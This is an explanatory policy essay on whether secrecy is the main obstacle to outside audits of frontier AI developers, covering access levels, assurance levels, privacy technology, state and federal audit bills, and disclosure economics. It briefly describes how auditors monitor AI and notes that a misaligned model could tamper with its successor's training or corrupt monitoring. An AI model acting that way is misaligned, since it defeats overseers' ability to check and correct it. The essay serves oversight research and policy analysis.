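# Whether confidentiality is the real obstacle to external oversight of AI developers

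## What outside oversight of AI developers involves

External oversight of an AI developer is scrutiny of its models and practices by people it does not employ. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They test their own models for safety and publish some of the results. Outsiders who want to check those results or look for problems the company missed need things that only the company can give them, some of them secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public: part of it would help malicious actors, and part, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

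If this kind of secrecy is the main obstacle to outside oversight, engineers can work on it, because cryptography and secure hardware offer ways to answer a question about data without showing anyone the data. But much of developers' resistance would remain if they also fear lawsuits, bad press or a late release.

### Who asks, and for what

Regulators and government institutes both ask AI developers to open their models to outside evaluation. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code does not define "appropriate", as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and developers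 have fixed safety problems that the two institutes found, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Nonprofits also act as evaluators. METR, which is funded by donations, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to their models. Commercial firms have entered the field too; Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Academics mostly rely on publicly available access, as did most evaluators of every kind when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025.

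The smallest request is to query a model, which means sending it inputs and reading its outputs, preferably before release and without the usage limits that ordinary customers face. Evaluators often want a version with the safety training and filters removed, because it better shows the worst the model could do if its safeguards failed. A larger request is for the model's weights and activations. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could use them to run the model. The activations are the internal values the model computes as it processes a particular input.

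Much of what auditors want to examine lies outside the model. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power, which should reveal any large training run that nobody disclosed. Auditors also want to interview staff, partly to learn whether people follow the written policies. They ask about internal deployments too, since a company may use a model in its own work long before the public sees it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor, and that a test shortly before release would come too late. This argument is the reason for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access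 close to an employee's. Anthropic began such an arrangement with a METR team in October 2026.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

People use the terms "verification", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, and Brundage and colleagues try to separate them. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a company trained a model with the amount of computing power it reported. Evaluation means measuring or describing properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as how often the model produces working code for a cyberattack. Assessment means either or both of these.

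An audit is more structured. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. In this report, a third-party audit must also draw on non-public information, so a professor who only tests a public chatbot has evaluated it without auditing its developer.

### Black-box and white-box access

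With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's weights and activations and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see how its behaviour changes. Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, the auditor might also see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.

These terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added two more. At the time, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. "Outside-the-box" access covers contextual information, including source code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents copying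 the weights, so a developer can allow deep inspection without handing the model over.

They argue that queries alone are not enough, first because a model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try. Queries can therefore reveal a failure but cannot show that none exists. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer that knows the test can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot tell whether the model declined a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it.

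White-box access helps with some of this. An auditor who can see gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, can calculate an input that makes the model fail instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing white-box attacks on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can also bring back dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Queries can produce examples in which it does or does not. But if a classifier working from the model's activations cannot tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander on this point. They concede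 that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access. It argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit and has some advantages: it works on any model regardless of design, exposes less to the auditor, and shows how the system would actually behave. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since calling query access the minimum does not mean it is enough. They differ mostly in emphasis, over when the extra evidence from deeper access justifies the extra exposure.

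Charnock and colleagues have since sorted access into three levels, which they match to the wording of the European code. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information about the model, the middle is grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest is white-box access with comprehensive information.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Assurance is the confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion. It depends on time, method and independence, as well as on the access the auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that confidence explicit. The costs below are their rough estimates.

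| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
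| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

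Up to AAL-2, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assumes that the company is not actively lying. The big step comes at AAL-3, where the auditor starts trying to rule out such lying. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no sign, in three weeks of queries, that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-3 auditor could report that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

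The higher levels also cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about what they examined and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier research model runs internally, or someone may loosen a filter the week after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that behaves well in a chat window is given tools and a long task. The public interface may also be secure while the storage for the weights is poorly guarded.

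In January 2026, the proposal described AAL-1 as achievable and cited METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. It set AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as still needing technical work. Each higher level provides more confidence but also lets outsiders see more of what a company would like to keep confidential.

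### The case that oversight and secrecy need not conflict

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that this trade-off is less fundamental than it looks. They define structured transparency as an arrangement that enforces, in advance, who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets its handler learn that a bag is safe without learning anything else about its contents.

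Ordinary information sharing has several problems. Once someone has a copy of a file, nothing technical stops them from misusing it (the copy problem). Sharing one fact usually reveals others, as when a driver's licence shown at a bar to prove the holder's age also reveals an address (the bundling problem). A trusted inspector who knows everything must also be watched by somebody (the recursive oversight problem). *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, adds that whoever holds the information can alter it before passing it on (the edit problem). In an AI audit, this could mean that the public uses a different model from the one the auditor approved.

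Suppose, then, that a government institute has a confidential set of questions about dangerous biology and wants to know how a company's confidential model scores on them. A structured arrangement would have to meet five conditions:

- The computation runs without the institute seeing the weights or the company seeing the questions (input privacy).
- Nobody can work backwards from the score to the weights or the questions (output privacy).
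- The institute can confirm that the model under test is the one the company named (input verification).
- Both sides can confirm that the agreed test, and no other, produced the score (output verification).
- Neither side can change the rules alone (flow governance).

The institute learns the score and the company keeps its model.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried something close to this with the nonprofit OpenMined. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, but the model was GPT-2, which is old and public, and the questions were also public. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) draw the boldest conclusion from such trials, arguing that the owners of AI models "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for turning researchers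 away.

Both groups of optimists acknowledge limits to the tools. Trask and colleagues stress that the tools enforce a flow of information but do not determine which flow is right, so someone still has to decide what the auditor may ask. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments so far, the owner could approve or refuse every question, and that legislation may be needed to compel owners who refuse.

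### The case that secrecy is one reason among several

A developer might refuse outside access even if it no longer feared a leak. Casper and colleagues made an early version of this sceptical argument in the same 2024 paper that called for white-box audits. They thought the fear of leaks could be addressed, but said a developer might also limit access because an audit could expose poor performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, harming the company's reputation and possibly leading to legal liability. Charnock and colleagues add that long evaluations take up staff time and can interfere with release schedules.

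This debate raises six possible obstacles to outside oversight. The first is secrecy, the worry that an audit will leak weights, trade secrets or personal data. The second is liability, the worry that a written finding of danger will later be used as evidence in court or before a regulator. The third is reputation, since a published finding can embarrass a company in front of its customers and investors. The fourth is bargaining power, since a developer that knows far more about its models than the regulator does is better placed to shape the rules. The fifth is time, since a test lasting weeks may delay a release while competitors go ahead. The sixth, auditor capacity, differs from the others because even a willing developer may find too few qualified auditors.

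Several of these obstacles can be real at once, so it helps to know which are binding, meaning that removing one alone would lead a developer to accept an audit. In an invented example, a developer rates the benefit of an audit at 10 and the drawbacks at 6 for leak risk, 5 for liability and 3 for delay. The drawbacks total 14, so the developer refuses. Removing the leak risk lowers the total to 8, and removing the liability instead lowers it to 9. The developer would accept in either case, so both obstacles are binding. Delay is not binding, because removing it alone leaves a total of 11, which is still more than the benefit.

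Now suppose the audit is worth only 7 to the same company. Removing the leak risk still leaves a cost of 8, so the company still refuses. Its fear of leaks is sincere and as strong as before, but removing any one obstacle is no longer enough to change its decision, and two would have to be removed. Evidence that developers worry about secrecy therefore does not settle whether better privacy technology would change their minds. The answer may also depend on what the company is asked to share. Model weights are well worth stealing but would mean little to a jury, while an incident log may be of little use to a thief but important in court.

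## What developers told legislators about mandatory audits

Since 2024, American legislators have drafted several bills that would require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Developers, investors and trade groups responded in letters and public statements, and secrecy was a small part of the reasons they chose to give. The companies argued mainly that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules, and that Congress should regulate it rather than the states.

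### Audit clauses in three state bills

California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. As passed in August 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required their developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would check whether the developer had met the bill's safety duties, such as following a written safety and security protocol, being able to shut a model down, and taking "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes. The auditor would see unredacted material, assess the developer's internal controls and list any violations. The developer would publish the report with trade secrets removed and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

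An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly described an outside check on each risk assessment before the developer used or released the model. The final clause set a yearly audit schedule instead, so no release would have had to wait for an auditor.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, citing the range of models it covered rather than its audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, quotes his warning that a law limited to the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

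New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a similar duty. According to the policy memo *AI Audits*, version A6453-A required a yearly third-party audit, a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor. Version A6453-B dropped the audit requirement but still required developers to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS says the audit clause met "fierce opposition", and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act without it in December 2025.

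Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not require audits at first. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement for yearly audits starting January 1, 2030, with a summary to the attorney general within 30 days. They deleted it on September 2, and Newsom signed the bill later that month. On audits, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside assessor.

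The SB 53 audit clause avoided two of the complaints about SB 1047. Its late start date left more than four years for standards and auditors to develop. SB 53 had also dropped SB 1047's liability for developers, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, counted among the older bill's most controversial provisions. These changes were not enough to save the clause, which stayed in the bill for two months at most. However, ordinary negligence law still applied, and an audit report could still have ended up in court. Legislators may also have been cautious after the veto. *AI Audits* links the deletions in both states to a wish to pass the bills more easily.

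### What the companies objected to

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23, offering to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. It also opposed letting a new state agency set standards, because the agency would have no experience of building frontier models.

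Anthropic did not ask legislators to remove the audit clause, and it asked them to fix wording that might have accidentally blocked outside testing. It mentioned leaks only when discussing the bill's whistleblower protections, which it said were broad enough to encourage spurious complaints that exposed its intellectual property.

Anthropic also proposed liability as an alternative to state enforcement. It said a company should share the blame for a catastrophe if flaws in its safety protocol contributed to it. The proposal suggests that lawsuits were not Anthropic's main fear, but it does not show that Anthropic was unconcerned about legal risk from audits. A company could accept liability for a rare catastrophe and still object to a yearly report that any plaintiff could quote.

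By August, legislators had adopted many of the changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. This time it objected to the audit clause. The state's Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic worried that the state could use this vague standard to impose detailed requirements indirectly, or that badly designed audits would miss the core safety questions. It thought the worst outcome unlikely, partly because companies would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations. It also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. It was concerned about who would write the auditors' rules and how clear they would be, and did not mention what auditors might see.

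OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the whole bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called for a "clear federal framework" and warned that SB 1047 could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI also preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

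Investors and trade groups also criticized the whole bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and said they would duplicate federal work.

A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the audit clause was removed. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and repeated that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. The clearest secrecy objection to SB 53 came from a think tank, the R Street Institute. Its *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that detailed public reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. That objection applies to publishing information,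 which a confidential audit would not necessarily require.

The table sorts the main objections by reason and by what each one was aimed at.

| Reason | Who gave it | Wording | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Anthropic, July 2024 | Whistleblowing that "leaks IP" | Whistleblower clause of SB 1047 |
| Secrecy | R Street Institute | "could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities" | Public reports under SB 53 |
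| Liability | Anthropic, July 2024 | Wanted experimentation, "not prescriptive enforcement" | State lawsuits before any harm |
| Cost | R Street Institute | "heavy compliance burdens" | SB 53's reporting duties |
| Delay | OpenAI, in Silicon Republic | Would slow innovation (paraphrase) | SB 1047 as a whole |
| Missing standards | Anthropic, July 2024 | "a nascent field" | State-set safety standards |
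| Missing standards | Anthropic, August 2024 | "enough ambiguity to raise concerns" | Audit clause of SB 1047 |
| Missing standards | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | "premature" | SB 1047 as a whole |
| Missing auditors | Anthropic in neither letter | None | None |
| State or federal authority | OpenAI, in OODA Loop | "a patchwork of state laws" | SB 1047 as a whole |
| State or federal authority | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | "would duplicate the federal efforts" | SB 1047 as a whole |

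Only Anthropic's August letter gives a specific reason for disliking the audit clause. For RAISE and SB 53, there is stronger evidence that industry opposed the audit clauses than there is about why. CSIS reports the opposition but doesn't break it down by reason.

Cost seems a weak explanation for the largest companies' objections. Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could probably manage the burden of SB 1047. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit would cost less than 1% of that amount. The comparison is rough because an audit of legal compliance is a different kind of audit. The cost of many different audits is a better argument. *AI Audits* describes how conflicting definitions, deadlines and publication rules could force a company to prepare the same evidence several times,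 while plaintiffs could choose the state with the broadest disclosures.

### Stated reasons and motives

The reason a company gives in a letter to a legislator may not be its motive. Companies choose arguments that they expect to persuade and that will look respectable in public. Asking Congress to act is easier to defend than opposing any outside checks, and it can have the same result. In the same week that OpenAI asked for federal rules, Anthropic told Newsom it feared that action by Congress "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". If Anthropic was right, waiting for Congress meant having no mandate for years. OpenAI's letter is consistent with either a sincere wish for one national law or an expectation that none would come.

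Developers may have cared about secrecy without raising it in their letters. SB 1047 already let them remove trade secrets from published reports, so a company worried about leaks may have felt that legislators had dealt with the problem. Companies can also raise sensitive concerns in private meetings. The letters show only that developers did not make secrecy their main public argument, even though it would have been an easy one to make.

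What developers did when the terms changed is better evidence. If a company says it wants federal rules and then supports a federal audit, its stated reason is more credible. If it raises a new objection instead, the stated reason was probably not what held it back.

### External evaluation in the EU's code

European developers had a similar fight over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that sets out how to meet the broad duties in the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do it internally. The code's drafters added external evaluation, and industry objected that this went beyond the act, according to CSIS. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

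The final code kept the clause but lets a developer skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. CSIS calls the clause a mandate with exemptions. *AI Audits* treats it as looser than that, because a developer can either include outside results in its report to regulators or explain why it has none. On both readings, the duty is less strict than the yearly audit in SB 1047.

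Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the EU's AI code of practice by September 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluation clause. Signing gives developers more legal certainty when they have to show that they comply with the AI Act. With that benefit and the exemptions, the clause did not deter these companies. But the exemptions are so broad that signing is weak evidence that a company would accept an audit it could not avoid.

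### The change in 2026

Illinois was the first of these states to keep a mandatory audit requirement in the law it passed. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have independent third-party audits every year and sets rules for access to records and publication of the results. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, contains a similar requirement but had not come close to passing when CSIS compared the laws in mid-2026.

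Other states worked on the supply of auditors and standards. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reports that California adopted two measures in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene groups that will develop audit standards. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors. These measures respond to the complaint that audits were premature, but they do not settle what a good audit should measure. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* still described reliable evaluation as an open problem.

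In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS says this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary arrangement.

Congress took up audits at the same time. On June 4, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit twice a year. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, says this could override the frontier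 AI laws that three states had passed.

Most of the anger was about the freeze. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Some conservatives disliked it too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Republican Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption (overriding state law) a "non-starter". A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from another bill. Combining the freeze with audits gave supporters of the freeze something to offer in exchange, but opponents of the freeze then had to oppose a bill containing audits.

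In July the two sponsors put the frontier safety part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets two levels of outside review. The thresholds use revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework.
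- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This reviewer judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, and reports at least every six months.

The licensed reviewer sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back or edit it first. A reviewer that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

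On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the audit proposal at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, but says that OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill.

### What developers would gain

The largest benefit for developers is a single set of rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the word "new" apparently doesn't spare laws already in force. The bill covers fewer subjects than the June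 draft, but its limit on state laws has no end date, while the earlier freeze would have expired after three years.

This answers the objection that OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce made in 2024. It also reflects a change in what a company could expect if Congress did nothing. When California was debating SB 1047, developers would probably face no audit if the bill failed. After Illinois passed SB 315, they faced one state audit and perhaps several more, so even a company that disliked audits might prefer one federal system. OpenAI's support is consistent with its earlier argument for federal rules, but does not prove that the argument was its real motive in 2024.

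The bill would also give developers some protection from the federal government. Its emergency process would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could ask for a hearing and later go to court. The government had already acted through other channels, using export controls on June 12 to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as CSIS notes. Whether the bill would have prevented that order depends on the legal grounds for it.

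The bill would give developers no special protection from lawsuits, although it would give the licensed reviewers immunity except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. States could also keep enforcing general laws that do not single out AI developers. The bill would therefore do little to persuade a company that refused audits mainly because it feared liability.

The two bills' terms on secrecy are more useful for judging OpenAI's position. SB 1047 gave auditors the unredacted material they needed. The FRONTIER Act gives reviewers unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At the largest companies, reviewers would report at least twice a year. If fear of leaks had been the decisive reason OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, the FRONTIER Act's broader access should have been harder for it to accept in 2026.

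Another possible explanation is that OpenAI accepted wider access because it expected better control over leaks. The FRONTIER Act lets companies set security terms for auditors, such as reviewing documents on the company's premises. SB 1047's audit clause did not mention such terms. If this explanation is right, confidentiality was a real obstacle, but ordinary rules about handling documents were enough to reduce it, without advanced cryptography. Public pressure may also have mattered, since the endorsement came after news of what the Transparency Coalition calls "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a platform for sharing AI models. Backing a proposal that Congress has not passed is also much easier for a company than opening its records to an auditor.

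## How to tell secrecy from other reasons for refusing

Several motives could explain why OpenAI opposed one audit bill in 2024 and backed another in 2026. We can separate them by writing a developer's decision as a sum and seeing which changes would alter the result.

### A model of the decision

A developer accepts an audit when

B > S + L + R + P + D

B is the audit's benefit to the developer, which might include customers' trust, compliance with a law, or early warning of a flaw. The drawbacks are leaked secrets (S), liability (L), damage to reputation (R), lost bargaining power (P) and delay (D). Each is measured as an expected loss, so a severe leak that almost never happens may count for less than a small but certain delay.

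Privacy technology lowers only S, because the audit must still produce an answer that a plaintiff can quote or a newspaper can print. The technology may also raise D, because engineers need time to set it up.

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, would each gain 10 from an audit and face total costs of 13. Privacy technology then cuts the secrecy cost to 1 for both.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
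| Benefit | 10 | 10 |
| Secrecy cost | 6 | 2 |
| All other costs | 7 | 11 |
| Total cost before | 13 | 13 |
| Total cost after secrecy falls to 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision after | Accepts | Still refuses |

Before the change, both companies' costs exceed the benefit by 3, so the technology has to save each of them more than 3. It saves Alder 5 but Birch only 1. If it also added 2 in delay, Alder's total cost would be 10, no lower than the benefit, and Alder would refuse too.

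The benefit can change too. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits will always cost something, so a responsible company that volunteers alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. If a law or a large customer raised the benefit to 14, Alder and Birch would both agree without any new technology.

In practice, the reasons for refusing overlap. A leaked incident log could lead to a lawsuit, for example, so preventing leaks would also reduce legal risk a little. But the findings that the auditor is supposed to report would still carry legal risk.

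### Why silence should look bad

Part of the benefit of an audit depends on what outsiders think of companies that refuse one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could profit by saying little about a product. In one example, the seller knows how many apples are in a box, from 0 to 100, and cannot lie about the number because the buyer can count them later. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

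The same reasoning applies to a group of companies. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outsiders value every silent company at the average of the silent group. If all of them are silent, that average is 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The average of the rest then falls to 0.25, which gives the companies above 0.25 a reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

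Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a "persuasion game", in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer or regulator responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The salesman or firm then does best by disclosing everything.

If outsiders reason like this about AI developers, fear of embarrassment alone cannot keep a developer silent. A poor safety score is embarrassing, but outsiders who see no score will assume a worse one. So when many developers refuse audits, either disclosure harms them in some way besides revealing bad news, or outsiders are not drawing the conclusion the theory predicts.

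### What a fixed cost changes

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, c, to this reasoning. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simplified version, in which c may be the cost of verifying the information or the harm done when competitors use it. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model works as follows:

1. A company of quality x gets x − c if it discloses.
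2. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of the silent companies.
3. Companies below some threshold T stay silent, so that average is T/2.
4. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and 60% of companies stay silent. Suppose secrecy accounts for 0.1 of that cost and privacy technology removes that part. Then c falls to 0.2 and the silent share falls to 40%. Companies with quality between 0.4 and 0.6 start to disclose, while the other costs keep the rest silent. The silent share falls by twice as much as the cost because the best of the silent companies disclose first, which lowers the average quality of those that remain silent.

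Smith also notes that no company discloses if the cost, c, is too high, which in this example means 0.5 or more. If c were 0.7, a technology that removed the 0.1 due to secrecy would lower it only to 0.6, and every company would still stay silent. The same technology can therefore have a large effect in one industry and none in another.

Only costs that a company incurs whatever the result belong in c. Delay and exposed trade secrets fit fairly well. Embarrassment does not, because a low x already includes it. Liability fits badly, since a finding of danger creates more legal risk than a clean report. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model along these lines, that the cost should depend on the company's value.

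A yearly audit also differs from these examples because the developer must agree to it before knowing the result. In Smith's account, disclosure does not change a company's price on average, because good news raises it as much as bad news lowers it. The cost of disclosing is therefore a pure loss, and the company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. This may help explain why even a careful developer would oppose mandatory audits. It would bear the costs every year, and much of the benefit of safer AI would go to other people.

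### When outsiders cannot tell who has tested

Companies also withhold information that competitors could not use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, which would move the company's share price without changing its future earnings. As Smith explains the model, outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

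Imagine 100 AI developers whose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Disclosure is free, but 25 of them, no better or worse than the others on average, have not tested for a certain danger. Of the 75 that have, the 25 with the worst results stay silent and the other 50 disclose. The silent group contains 25 untested developers with an average quality of 1/2 and 25 developers with bad results and an average quality of 1/6. Outsiders cannot tell them apart, so they value every silent developer at 1/3. A developer that knows its quality is below 1/3 gains by staying silent.

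Privacy technology would not persuade any of these 25 companies, because they lose nothing by keeping their results secret. Proof of who had tested would do more. If outsiders knew that all 100 had tested, companies with bad results could no longer pass for untested ones, and unravelling would start again.

The disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly help, since a developer that reports an outside assessment but publishes no results invites suspicion. But the developer could avoid this by not hiring an assessor. The basic model leaves out that choice because it assumes that chance determines whether a company is informed. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a series of later models in which unravelling also fails, because outsiders are unsure how much evidence a company has and the company cannot prove that it has no more.

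### Where the theory fits AI developers badly

An AI developer may not know how dangerous its model is, unlike Grossman's seller, who knows how many apples are in the box. Brundage and colleagues say that internal testing falls short partly because developers have limited ability to anticipate the external risks of their own systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise says that the value of developers' transparency is limited by the information they have. A silent developer may therefore be ignorant of the risks rather than hiding them. Even a company that has been honest about everything it knows has a reason to avoid an audit, because the audit could reveal problems it didn't know about.

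The theory also assumes that a company can state its quality cheaply and that others can check it. Counting apples is easy, but there is no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe. Grossman saw a similar difficulty with houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask. A law requiring sellers to disclose known defects might help there. Grossman otherwise argued against such laws when disclosure is free, but warned readers to treat that conclusion with "extreme caution" when disclosure is costly.

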